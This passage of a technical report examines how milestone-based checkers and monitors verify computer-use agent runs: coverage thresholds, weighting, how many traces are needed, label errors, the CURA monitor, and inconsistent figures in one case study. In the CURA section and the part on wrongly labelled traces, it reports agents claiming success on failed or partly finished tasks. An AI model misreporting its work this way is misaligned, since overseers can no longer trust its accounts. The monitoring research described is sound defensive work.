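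The language model separately writes a formal model of the same part of the manual. A program called a solver then looks for sequences of tool calls that satisfy the checks but not the formal model, or the reverse. Each disagreement helps find a mistake. However, if the language model misreads the manual the same way both times, the checks and the formal model agree, and the solver misses the mistake.

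## What happens to false passes when the coverage threshold is lowered?

Sharma and colleagues typically require 100% coverage and report no results at lower thresholds. One reason to lower the threshold is that the checker sometimes fails to recognise a screen. Suppose a model has 20 milestones and the checker recognises each with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A perfect run then has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of reaching full coverage, so about a third of perfect runs raise false alarms.

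Allowing one or two missing milestones removes most of these false alarms if the checker uses the longest common subsequence. It hardly helps with the waiting matcher, which counts nothing after the first milestone it fails to find:

| Threshold | Milestones that may be missing | Perfect runs that reach it (longest common subsequence) | Perfect runs that reach it (waiting matcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
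| 100% | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 95% | 1 | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 2 | 99% | 70% |

A run also fails if the checker doesn't recognise its last screen, whatever the threshold. The checker's mistakes may also not be independent. For example, if someone switches the computer to a dark colour theme, the checker may miss most of the screens in a run, in which case allowing two omissions won't help.

The other reason is that some milestones may not be necessary states. A newsletter offer, for example, could be a milestone only because it happened to appear in every training run.

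### What a lower threshold lets through

Lowering the threshold can only turn fails into passes. It never adds a false alarm, and it never removes a false pass.

Suppose a model has eight milestones, of which five are necessary states, including the last screen, and three are not. All the runs below end on the right screen:

| Run | Coverage | At 100% | At 75% | At 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, lacks one unnecessary milestone | 87.5% | fails | passes | passes |
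| Correct, lacks all three unnecessary milestones | 62.5% | fails | fails | passes |
| Incorrect, skips one necessary state | 87.5% | fails | passes | passes |
| Incorrect, skips two necessary states | 75% | fails | passes | passes |

At 75%, the check accepts a run that skipped two necessary states and rejects a correct run that lacked three incidental screens. No threshold can accept the correct run and reject the incorrect one, because the incorrect run has higher coverage. Coverage weights every missing milestone equally.

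The number of harmful combinations also grows quickly. The model has seven milestones apart from the last screen. A run can lack one of them in seven ways, four of which are harmful, or two of them in 21 ways, 18 of which are harmful. These counts are not probabilities, so most runs that lack two milestones may still be correct if the agent rarely skips a necessary state.

### Short models

With n milestones, coverage can only be a multiple of 1/n. A threshold of θ therefore allows n(1 − θ) omissions, rounded down:

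| Milestones | Allowed at 95% | Allowed at 90% | Allowed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With five milestones, a threshold of 80% allows any one to be missing, and any higher threshold requires all five. In the VS Code task, a threshold of 80% would accept the run that skipped the Main Window. If the count leaves out the last screen, as in Sharma and colleagues' pseudocode, 80% allows no omissions. Setting the number of milestones that may be missing is clearer than setting a percentage.

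### False passes that no threshold prevents

Raising the threshold can reject a run only if it lacks a milestone. This has no effect when merging has removed a necessary state from the list, when the checker treats an empty results pane as equivalent to a full one, or when the agent reaches every milestone but also deletes a file. Coverage can be 100% in all three cases. A tester who finds a false pass should therefore check its coverage first. If coverage is 100%, the fault is in the model or the equivalence rule, or the check needs a separate test for side effects.

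### Weights

An alternative to lowering the threshold is to weight the milestones and score each run by dividing the weight of its matched milestones by the total weight. In the model with eight milestones, suppose the five necessary states each have a weight of 2 and the three unnecessary ones each have a weight of 1, for a total of 13. A correct run that skips all three unnecessary milestones scores 10/13, or 77%. An incorrect run that skips only one necessary state scores 11/13, or 85%, which is still higher than the correct run.

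With a weight of 4 for each necessary state, the total is 23. The correct run scores 20/23, or 87%, and the incorrect one scores at most 19/23, or 83%. A threshold of 85% now separates them. In general, each necessary state must weigh more than all the unnecessary milestones together.

The passing traces can't supply these weights, because every milestone occurs in all of them, but failed runs can help. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores states to train agents. One part of the score is the success rate of the runs that visit a state minus the success rate of all runs. Suppose five of ten runs succeeded. If the five successful runs and one failed run reached the Main Window, its success rate is 5/6, or 83%, which is 33 percentage points above the average. If all ten runs opened the Start Menu, it scores 0. The Start Menu may still be necessary, since a state that every failed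 run reaches can't score above 0. Qian and colleagues also warn that a state may score highly even when entering it makes little progress, and they add tests for that.

Removing a requirement is sometimes better than giving it a low weight. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* scores runs against a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A language model writes a rubric for each task. Early rubrics contained "phantom criteria" that nobody had asked for. For a task about finding a concert and the artist's songs, one rubric also required ticket information and links. Such criteria add to the total points and make good runs fail, just as unnecessary milestones do. The fix was to instruct the language model to include only what the task requires.

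The same verifier has conditional criteria. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the verifier drops the criterion that doesn't apply from both the points earned and the points available. A login-page milestone could likewise count only if the agent was logged out at the start, but someone would have to write that condition, and the trace would have to show whether it held.

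### Mandatory milestones

A simpler rule has the same effect as weights large enough to separate the runs above. It requires a run to match every mandatory milestone and applies the threshold only to the others. Both approaches require the tester to know which milestones are mandatory.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, uses a similar distinction. Its verifier requires every action in the reference solution that changes the environment, but doesn't limit how much the agent reads. A tester could likewise make a payment confirmation mandatory and apply the coverage threshold to menus. This would miss some necessary steps that only read information, such as checking a schedule before sending an invitation.

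A language model can propose a first list of milestones. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the valid plans. A person can then compare these with the milestones from the traces.

An average can hide a missing requirement when all the other parts are right. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues avoid this within each milestone by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores of the fields before taking a root. If a text message has the right wording but the wrong phone number, the phone number field can score 0, which makes the whole milestone score 0. However, they average the scores of different milestones, so one failed milestone lowers the total without making it 0.

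Some developers combine a lower threshold with separate requirements. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a small computer-use model, counts a run as successful on its rubric if it scores above 0.8. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a later system that accepts runs for training if they score 0.8 or more and also pass two other checks. One rejects runs with loops or needless steps, and the other rejects runs in which the agent went past a critical point without the user's approval.

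### Measuring both kinds of error

To measure false alarms, a tester needs passing runs that the learning procedure did not use, because the training traces always have full coverage.

More held-out passing runs allow a tighter bound on the false-alarm rate. A check that wrongly rejected 10% of good runs would accept 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). So if 29 held-out passing runs raise no false alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. With only ten such runs, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 26%.

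Measuring false passes requires runs that ought to fail, because a checker that accepted everything would raise no false alarms on passing runs. The checker in *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026) compares agents' calls to other programs with a written specification. The final version accepted all 45 valid examples and rejected 43 of 44 with planted errors. An early version had caught only 57% to 80% of the planted errors, which testing on valid examples alone could not have shown.

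A tester who has few failed runs can create some by deleting states from good traces. Deleting a listed milestone shows whether the checker detects its absence and which omissions a lower threshold accepts. It is more useful to delete each state that a person considers necessary, whether or not it is on the list. In the shop example, a good trace with the billing form deleted still passes at a 100% threshold, which shows that the model has lost that requirement.

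The deletions should be from the middle of the trace, because a run missing its last screen fails at every threshold and so can't show the effect of lowering it. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) makes a similar point about models that judge whether a sequence of states matches a video. A model may reject sequences with a visibly wrong start and still miss errors in the middle, so the harder tests use sequences with the correct start and end.

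Testing each faulty run together with a good one also helps. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built 637 pairs, each containing one version of a run with a planted fault and one without. They score a verifier by subtracting the share of clean runs it flags from the share of faults it detects, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 0. Theirs detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs, for a score of 95 percentage points. A tester could compute this difference at several thresholds.

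Planted faults may not resemble an agent's own mistakes. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, notes this limitation of its altered reference solutions and so also tests its verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. Of the runs the verifier accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged the runs from a list of the actions and criteria.

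The measurements apply only to the checker that produced them, so a tester who changes the model that compares screenshots has to measure false passes and false alarms again. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing verifier reduced false passes from 45% to 10% of failed runs on one dataset, but raised false alarms from 24% to 44% of successful runs.

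### What CURA guarantees

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold with a formal limit on false alarms. While a computer-use agent works, the monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as long outputs, phrases like "not working" and a lack of new screens. It raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold. The monitor does not use milestones.

The procedure for setting the threshold uses successful runs kept out of the rest of the training. It starts with a threshold so high that it raises few alarms and lowers it step by step. At each step, an exact binomial test, the same kind of calculation as the one with 29 runs, checks whether the false-alarm rate could still be above the chosen limit. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails the test and uses the one before it.

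With at least 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate on successful runs stays within the limit. This means that if someone repeated the procedure with many fresh sets of calibration runs, at least 95% of the resulting thresholds would keep the rate within the limit. The guarantee requires new successful runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested the monitor on 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent completed 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the failures, the agent claimed success. The last column of the table follows from their counts:

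| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 (2.4%) | 20 (28.2%) | 74% |
| 10% | 19 (6.6%) | 30 (42.3%) | 61% |
| 20% | 46 (15.9%) | 43 (60.6%) | 48% |

These counts include the runs that set the thresholds, so Kumar and colleagues also split the successful runs 200 times into separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing. The false-alarm rate on the test set exceeded the limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, which is close to the 5% the guarantee allows.

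The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. With the 10% limit, the monitor missed 41 of the 71 failures, including all five on document and media-player tasks. The missed failures typically ended quickly, with the agent confidently claiming success. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, so Kumar and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold after such a change.

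A tester could set a coverage threshold the same way. Suppose there are 61 held-out passing runs and the limit is 10%, so the binomial test permits at most two false alarms. Suppose also that the check wrongly rejects no runs if it allows two missing milestones, two runs if it allows one, and nine runs if it allows none. The tester would then allow one missing milestone, which is the strictest setting that meets the limit on false alarms. This setting may still let through runs that skip a necessary state, and the tester can find out how many only by checking failing runs.

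### When most runs are good

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common failures are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the check catches 40 of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 good ones. That makes about 48 false alarms, so 40 of 88 alarms, or 45%, are correct. If 500 of the runs were bad and the check had the same error rates, it would catch 400 bad runs and wrongly reject 25 good ones, and 94% of its alarms would be correct.

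Lowering the threshold might halve the false alarms to 24 but reduce the bad runs caught from 40 to 30, which would double the false passes from 10 to 20. Of the remaining alarms, 56% would be correct. The change would be an improvement only if avoiding 24 false alarms matters more than catching those 10 bad runs. Sharma and colleagues note that their accuracy figure treats all errors alike, although some may be more serious than others.

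A high share of correct alarms can also mislead when most runs fail. Cho and colleagues simulated a monitor that flags agents for signs such as repeating themselves. On SWE-agent's runs, 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but that was only 1.02 times the share of failures among all the runs, so flagging runs at random would have been correct almost as often.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that how accurate alarms must be depends on what happens after them. If a second attempt repairs a share r of the failed runs and spoils a share d of the good ones, and a share p of the alarms are right, retrying helps on balance when pr > (1 − p)d, or equivalently p > d/(r + d). With r = 30% and d = 10%, more than a quarter of the alarms must be right. In the example with 1,000 runs, 45% are right, so retrying would help. If the second attempt repaired only 5% of failures, p would have to exceed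 67%, and retrying would do more harm than good.

### Reviewing borderline runs

A check can pass runs with full coverage, reject those that lack many milestones, and send the rest for review. The reviewer can then see which milestone is missing and decide whether the agent skipped it or the checker failed to recognise it. A lower threshold would accept the run in both cases.

In the first example, if a second look also has a 0.98 probability of recognising a milestone, independently of the first look, the probability that both miss it is 0.02², or 0.0004. A perfect run with 20 milestones then reaches full coverage 99% of the time, even with the threshold still at 100%. The gain will be smaller if the same screens are difficult both times, and a second look can also mistake another screen for the missing one.

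Shi and colleagues use fixed rules to check the stages of a run that look sound, and reserve more expensive language-model reviews for stages with low or uncertain scores. The weakest stages get a more thorough review. A run that skips a mandatory milestone should also get a language-model review, even if its total coverage is high.

Human reviewers also disagree about borderline cases. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, pairs of people scored the same runs from 0 to 1, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average, often enough to put one above the 0.8 threshold and the other below it. When shown the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 of their judgments about whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One reviewer had given too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct, such as one where the agent found a list of maps but never gave it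 to the user.

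## How many passing traces are enough?

Sharma and colleagues build their models from 2 to 10 passing traces and use three in their case study. Since an extra trace can only remove milestones, a model learned from too few traces tends to require states that correct runs can skip. We can calculate how many false alarms this causes.

### False requirements from small samples

Suppose an optional state appears in a share p of correct runs, and the n training traces are independent correct runs. All n contain the state with probability pⁿ, and it then becomes a milestone if the merged graph has no loops. The next correct run lacks the state with probability 1 − p and, at a coverage threshold of 100%, fails. The probability that this state causes a false alarm is therefore:

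pⁿ × (1 − p)

| Share of correct runs with the state | 3 traces | 10 traces | 30 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 75% | 10.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

A state that appears in half of correct runs soon drops off the list, because some training trace lacks it. A state that appears in 99% of them usually stays on the list but causes few false alarms, because few correct runs lack it. States in between cause the most false alarms. For n traces, the worst case is a state that appears in a fraction p = n/(n + 1) of correct runs, which is 75% for three traces and 91% for ten. Such a state causes a false alarm in 10.5% of correct runs after three traces and in 3.5% after ten. It takes 37 traces to keep this figure below 1% for every value of p.

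A correct run is more likely to fail when there are several optional states. With five independent ones, each at p = 75%, a correct run fails against a model learned from three traces with probability 1 − (1 − 0.105)⁵, or 43%. With ten traces, it fails about 7% of the time. If the five states had p = 91% instead, it would still fail 16% of the time with ten traces.

These figures are averages over many possible training sets, and one tester's result can differ greatly from them. After three traces, the most likely outcome is a model that wrongly treats two of the five states at p = 75% as milestones and so rejects 44% of correct runs. About one tester in 15 would get a model with no false milestones, and about one in 75 would get a model with all five, which would reject 76% of correct runs.

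The states may also not be independent. If a slow computer makes all five appear together, so that each run has either all of them or none, only 10.5% of correct runs fail after three traces.

The Loading Screen in the VS Code example appears in two of the three traces. If it appears in two thirds of all correct runs, there was a 30% chance that all three traces would contain it, and the model would then have required it.

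### When new traces stop changing the model

A tester doesn't know p in advance, but can keep adding traces until new ones stop changing the model. Cohen and Maoz (2014), in *The confidence in our k-Tails*, made this idea precise for k-tails, which merges states that have the same possible next k steps. They call a set of traces *k-complete* if no further trace from the program would change the resulting model. Checking this directly would require knowing all the program's possible traces, so they estimate it from the traces collected and call the estimate *k-confidence*. In *Have we seen enough traces?* (2015), they extended the approach to two other kinds of algorithm, including Synoptic, and evaluated it on 24 models from nine sources.

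In *Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees* (2015), Busany and Maoz replaced the estimate with a statistical test. They used a version of k-tails whose result depends only on which sequences of k consecutive events occur in the traces, so a trace can change the model only if it contains a new sequence. Their procedure reads traces in random order and counts how many in a row contain no new sequence. A new sequence resets the count to zero, and the procedure stops when the count reaches a number N.

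To be 99% confident that the next trace has less than a 5% chance of containing something new, Busany and Maoz require N = 77 consecutive traces with nothing new. Such a long series would be unlikely if novelty were common. If the chance of novelty were exactly 5%, 77 traces in a row would contain nothing new 1.9% of the time (0.95⁷⁷), so a strict 99% requires 90 traces. The figure of 77 comes from an approximation called the Jeffreys interval. In a longer paper with the same title, Busany and Maoz (2016) switched to the more cautious Wilson interval, which gives 130.

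N doesn't depend on k or on how many traces are available. But a larger k makes new sequences more common, so the count takes longer to reach N.

Busany and Maoz tried the 2015 version with k = 3 on four state machines from earlier publications, which had 6 to 18 states and 28 to 209 transitions. They generated about 2,000 random traces from each and repeated the procedure 30 times at each of three confidence levels from 85% to 99%. It stopped after an average of 60 to 800 traces, depending on the machine and the confidence level. At that point, between 0.01% and 2.45% of the possible three-event sequences had not appeared. The chance of novelty was below 5% in every experiment. This is reassuring because the calculation of N ignores the fact that each reset gives the procedure another chance to stop too early.

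The test assumes that the traces are independent samples of how people use the program, and that neither the program nor its environment changes. Busany and Maoz warn against using it unmodified to judge a test suite, because someone chose the suite's runs deliberately. The same warning applies when a tester picks ten typical runs of an agent.

The tester can easily adapt the procedure to milestones by resetting the count only when a trace removes one. If the merged graph has no loops, a trace removes a milestone exactly when the current model would have rejected that trace at a 100% threshold. After 29 consecutive traces that remove no milestones, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, by the same calculation as for 29 held-out passing runs. The 95% figure is slightly too high because the count restarts after each removal here too. The tester might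 need 35 or 40 traces in total, including those before the last removal, which is several times as many as Sharma and colleagues use.

### How many traces a full model needs

A checker that follows every step of a run needs a model with every permitted transition. Cho and colleagues give a bound on the number of traces needed to see them all. Suppose there are r transitions and each occurs in at least a share p of traces. One transition is missing from n independent traces with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that any is missing is at most:

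r × (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of n ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ) traces is enough to keep this below a chosen limit δ. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues take r = 51, p = 1% and δ = 5%, which gives about 693 traces.

We can also fix the number of traces and ask which transitions they secure. With the same 51 transitions and the same 95% confidence, the answer is p = 1 − (0.05/51)^(1/n):

| Traces | Transitions secured are those in at least |
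|---|---|
| 3 | 90% of runs |
| 10 | 50% of runs |
| 30 | 21% of runs |
| 100 | 7% of runs |
| 693 | 1% of runs |

Three traces are thus enough for little beyond the steps that nearly every run takes. The formula adds up the probabilities as if no two transitions were ever missing together, so it somewhat overestimates the number needed. But the proof doesn't account for the last step of Cho and colleagues' procedure, which deletes most transitions that occurred only once. If each transition has to appear in at least two traces, the same calculation gives about 920 traces. Cho and colleagues also found that dependence between traces raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

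In their data, replay fitness levelled off well before the model stopped gaining states. On SWE-agent's runs, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 traces, but rare commands kept adding states until about 1,200. Three smaller datasets reached 0.99 after 8, 20 and 40 traces. A model with a fitness of 0.99 can still lack many rare transitions, so a checker that rejects a run for one unknown step could reject correct runs.

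A tester with three traces also doesn't know that there are 51 transitions. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem for things that are either present or absent in each sample, such as species at a site or mutations in a patient. They put an upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen thing, and stop sampling when the limit falls below a chosen level. If there are M possible things, a simple limit after n samples is ln(M/α)/n at confidence 1 − α, which is Cho and colleagues' bound rearranged. If M is unlimited, they prove that no limit based only on the number of samples can always hold, and they give one that also uses how often each thing appeared.

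They tested these rules with simulated recording errors that created species seen only once. The rules remained stable, whereas rules based on the estimated share of the population already seen could stop too early or take far more samples. A screenshot that the equivalence rule fails to recognise has a similar effect to these errors, because it adds a state seen only once. The simulated errors only added false species, so the test doesn't show how the rules handle traces with wrong labels.

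### Earlier attempts to learn from few traces

Automata-learning researchers studied sparse data long before computer-use agents existed. *STAMINA* (Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues, 2012) describes a competition to learn models of software from examples. According to *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* (Heule and Verwer), the organisers generated 100 random state machines with about 50 states each. They varied the number of different events from 2 to 50 and gave entrants all, half, a quarter or an eighth of the training sequences. Entrants then had to predict which of 1,500 new sequences each machine would accept.

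On the hardest problems, with 50 events and an eighth of the data, the established algorithm EDSM scored 52%, where guessing would score 50%. Heule and Verwer's winning program scored 95%. It preferred to merge states that could be followed by many of the same events. In software, where each state usually allows only a few of the possible events, this overlap is a good sign that two states are equivalent. Once merging had made the problem small enough, the program passed it to a satisfiability solver, which searches for an exact solution to logical constraints. It also built many models using some random choices and combined their answers by vote. With half of the data it reached 99%, the competition's standard for success. But the training data included sequences that the machine rejects, which a tester with only passing traces doesn't have.

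Alsaeedi (2016), in *Improving Software Model Inference by Combining State Merging and Markov Models*, a doctoral thesis, worked on the harder case with a few long traces and no negative examples. The method, EDSM-Markov, first records which events ever follow each short sequence of events. When it considers a merge, it counts the places where the merged model would contradict this record, and avoids merges that cause many contradictions. Alsaeedi compared it with SiccoN, which had done best in an earlier comparison of existing methods. The tests used 60 random machines of roughly 10 to 40 states, with five training sets for each. The scores give equal weight to sequences the machine accepts and those it rejects:

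| Training traces | EDSM-Markov | SiccoN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 85% | 71% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% |
| 7 | 96% | 86% |

The method averaged 85% with three traces, but those traces were very long, so a tester with three runs of an agent may not do as well. For a machine with 20 states and about 60 transitions, each trace had 800 steps, which gave 2,400 steps in total. Three agent runs of 30 screens each give only 90. The method also depended on many different events. When there were only half as many events as states, it merged too much with fewer than seven traces.

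The newer methods for agents need fewer traces mainly because they have less to learn. The competition required a model that classified nearly every sequence correctly. Cho and colleagues need only the pairs of actions that follow each other, and Sharma and colleagues need only a list of required states. Language models also help by matching screens across runs.

### Why milestones need fewer traces

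A complete graph has to contain every rare detour, but a list of milestones can ignore any detour that only adds screens. Suppose a program has 20 pop-ups, each of which appears independently in 1% of correct runs. Ten training traces will miss most of them. A checker that rejects any unknown step would then fail about 17% of correct runs, while a milestone check would fail none.

Only detours that skip a milestone matter. A single passing trace without an optional state removes that state from the list of milestones, so states that correct runs often skip are removed first. A state that 1% of correct runs skip could stay on the list for hundreds of traces, but it causes false alarms in at most 1% of correct runs.

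### Wrongly labelled traces

The same property means that one bad trace can remove a necessary state from the list. Suppose 5% of the traces labelled as passing come from incorrect runs. The chance of including at least one bad trace is 14% with three traces, 40% with ten, and 79% with 30. Using more traces therefore reduces false alarms but increases the risk of false passes.

The damage from a bad run depends on whether it skipped a necessary state. A run that reached every necessary state and then saved the wrong text removes nothing from the list, but a run that skipped the Main Window removes that milestone, and adding more correct traces can't restore it.

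Labels can easily be wrong in more than 5% of cases. In the audit by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, a language model found violations in at least 27% of the runs the benchmark had counted as successes. Many of these violations, however, concerned what the agent said and would not change a list of states. Labels based on an agent's own report of success are also risky, because agents sometimes report success after doing only part of a task.

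A tester soon notices a false milestone because good runs start to fail, but gets no such warning about a lost one, because bad runs then pass. It is therefore worth reviewing every training trace that removes a milestone. Either the state was optional or the trace was wrongly labelled as passing, and a person can usually tell which. This takes little work, because each such trace removes at least one milestone, so there can't be more of them than there were states in the first trace.

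### Keeping states found in most traces

Another safeguard is to count a state as a milestone if it appears in most training traces, even if a few lack it. This changes the list of milestones, whereas a lower coverage threshold lets a new run pass despite missing some of them, whichever they are.

The table shows the effect of mislabelling 5% of traces in the worst case, where every mislabelled trace skips the same necessary state. The last column uses the five optional states from before, each present in 75% of runs.

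| A state is required if it appears in | Necessary state lost | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| all of 3 traces | 14% | 43% |
| all of 10 | 40% | 7% |
| at least 9 of 10 | 9% | 27% |
| all of 30 | 79% | 0.02% |
| at least 27 of 30 | 6% | 5% |

With ten traces, tolerating one absence protects the necessary state but nearly quadruples the false alarms. With 30 traces, tolerating three absences protects the necessary state better and causes fewer false alarms than requiring a state to appear in all of ten traces. Larger samples make it easier to distinguish a state that correct runs skip a quarter of the time from one that only mislabelled runs skip.

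The rule works badly with three traces. If a state needed to appear in only two of them, the Loading Screen in the VS Code example would become a requirement. Alsaeedi rejected frequency cut-offs for a similar reason. Cook and Wolf had removed noise by discarding event sequences whose probability was below a threshold. Alsaeedi assumed that the training data was sparse but had no noise, so a rare sequence may be valid but have had few chances to occur.

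### Traces from one machine or one agent

The calculation with pⁿ assumes that each trace is an independent sample. Suppose a licence notice appears every time on 75% of computers and never on the rest. Ten traces from ten different computers will all contain the notice 5.6% of the time, but ten traces from one computer will all contain it 75% of the time, the same as for a single trace. The chance that a correct run on another computer fails because it lacks the notice rises from 1.4% to 19%.

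In Sharma and colleagues' case study, all the passing traces came from one configuration of a virtual machine. This is fine if every later run uses the same configuration, because a notice that always appears in that configuration will also appear in the new runs. The training runs need to vary in the same ways as the runs to be checked, such as in screen size, user account, language or whether the program has been opened before.

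An agent's habits can have the same effect. If one version always opens the Search Dialog through a menu, the menu becomes a milestone, and a later version that uses a keyboard shortcut will fail the check. To test how far such habits differ, Cho and colleagues compared customer-service traces from four language models doing the same tasks. A behaviour model built from one language model's traces could follow, on average, 96% of the steps in another's on airline tasks, 97% on retail tasks and 99% on telecom tasks. Within a single language model's traces, the figure was 100%. A behaviour model built from all four language models' traces could follow every step of each.

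So the tools and the task seem to determine most of what these agents do. But at 96%, one step in 25 is unknown, so a checker that rejects any unknown step could fail many correct runs when the agent changes. Mixing traces from several agents mostly solves this, and takes no more work than collecting the same number from one.

### Software that changes later

A software update can make passing traces out of date, however many there are. Some changes are obvious, such as a new version of VS Code that replaces the Search Dialog with a side panel. Every correct run then fails the check at once, and the list of missing milestones shows why.

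An added requirement is harder to notice. Suppose an online shop introduces a page where customers must confirm their age. The old model accepts runs with or without that page, so a run that bypasses it because of a fault will pass.

Adding new traces to the old ones doesn't fix this. The old traces don't contain the age page, so it can't become a milestone while they remain in the training set. If the update also replaced the billing form with a new one, neither form would be in all the traces, and the model would require neither. With each update, a model trained on the accumulated traces would require fewer milestones. The tester has to collect new traces and discard the ones from before the change, or at least those that pass through the part that changed.

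A tester can compare traces from before and after an update to find out what changed. *XLOG*, a project page that collects Maoz's work with several co-authors, summarises two methods. The first, from 2018, highlights sequences of k events that occur in one set of traces but not the other. The second, from 2019, also takes frequencies into account. The tester chooses how large a difference must be to matter and how strong the evidence for it must be, and the tool reports only the differences that meet both criteria.

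Such a test needs more than three traces of each version. Suppose a state appears in all three old traces and in none of the three new ones. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six traces contain the state, and two of them separate the versions perfectly. A difference this clear would arise by chance 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With four traces of each version, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

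## How well have such checks worked in experiments?

The complete method, from recorded traces to a verdict based on milestones, has one published test. Sharma and colleagues tried it on 28 runs of an agent in VS Code and left a larger study for future work. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or a test on bugs that arose in real software. Researchers have run larger experiments on related checks, which follow every step of a run, inspect its final state or compare it with written rules.

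### The VS Code case study

Sharma and colleagues used a custom extension for VS Code and two virtual machines. One machine had the extension, and its runs supplied the correct traces. The other machine lacked the extension, which stood in for a bug in the product. They built the model from three passing runs and tested it on the remaining 25:

| Kind of run | Runs | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
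| Passing | 11 | 11 |
| Failing because of the product bug | 11 | 11 |
| Failing because of an error by the agent | 3 | 3 |

The check made no false passes and no false alarms, but 25 runs are too few to show that either error is rare. With 14 failing runs, the 95% interval for the false-pass rate runs from 0 to 23%. With 11 passing runs, the interval for false alarms runs from 0 to 28%. (These intervals are two-sided, so they are a little wider than the one-sided limits in the earlier examples with 10 and 29 runs.)

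The intervals also assume that runs are independent, but the failing runs were not. All 11 product bugs had the same cause, the missing extension. A run without the extension can't show any screen that the extension produces, so if even one such screen was a milestone, the check would reject all 11 runs for the same reason. Those runs are good evidence that a model built from three traces can detect one missing feature, but we can learn little from them about subtler bugs, such as an extension that opens normally and then displays the wrong result. Sharma and colleagues don't say what the extension did or list the milestones that the failing runs lacked, so it is hard to judge how difficult the test was.

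Only the three agent errors had a different cause, and with so few cases the confidence interval for the false-pass rate is 0 to 71%.

Sharma and colleagues also had the system decide whether the product or the agent caused each failure. The distinction matters because developers need to fix a product bug but can often rerun the test after an agent error. The system correctly identified 8 of the 11 product bugs and 1 of the 3 agent errors, or 9 of 14 failures (64%). Calling every failure a product bug would have been right for 11 of the 14 (79%). The task is hard for a model of this kind because a missing milestone looks the same whether the product failed to show a screen or the agent never opened it.

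### Figures that don't add up

As a baseline, Sharma and colleagues asked the agent whether each run had succeeded. They report that it wrongly claimed success on one failing run and wrongly reported failure on one passing run. If those were its only mistakes in the 25 test runs, its scores should have been much higher than the ones they give:

| Measure | Reported | Implied by two mistakes in 25 runs |
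|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 92% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 91% or 93% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 91% or 93% |
| F1 | 69.8% | 91% or 93% |

Precision is the share of the agent's positive reports that were right, and recall is the share of positive runs that the agent found. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The last column has two values because "positive" could mean either a passing run or a failing one.

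An accuracy of 82.2% is impossible on 25 runs, since 20 correct judgments give 80% and 21 give 84%. It is also impossible on all 28 runs, where the nearest value is 23/28, or 82.1%. A recall of exactly 60% is impossible too, because in groups this small it requires the number of positive runs to be a multiple of five, and the test had 11 passing runs and 14 failing ones.

The smallest set that fits all four figures contains 73 runs. In it, the agent would have found 15 of the 25 positive runs and wrongly classified 3 of the other 48 as positive. Sharma and colleagues may have computed the baseline on a larger set, but they don't mention one or explain how they got the figures.

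The discrepancy affects how much more accurate the learned model appears than the agent's own report. The difference is 17.8 percentage points with the published scores, but 8 points with two mistakes in 25 runs. The 8-point difference comes from two runs on which the methods disagreed. If the methods were equally good, both disagreements would favour the learned model a quarter of the time.

A further problem concerns the system's F1 for identifying agent errors, which Sharma and colleagues give as 52.2%. It found one of three, so its recall was 1/3. Even with perfect precision, the highest possible F1 is:

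2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 50%

If the system also classified the three misjudged product bugs as agent errors, its precision was 1/4 and its F1 only 29%. An F1 of 52.2% requires at least six correctly identified agent errors, but the test contained only three. The paper does not explain the 52.2% either. The counts for the learned model's pass and fail verdicts, however, are consistent with each other.

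### Predicting failure from the steps of a run

Cho and colleagues used far more data, trying to predict failure on nine datasets of 500 to 8,337 runs each. Their models track every step of a run and were learned from both successful and failed runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about milestones learned from passing runs.

They measure prediction with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

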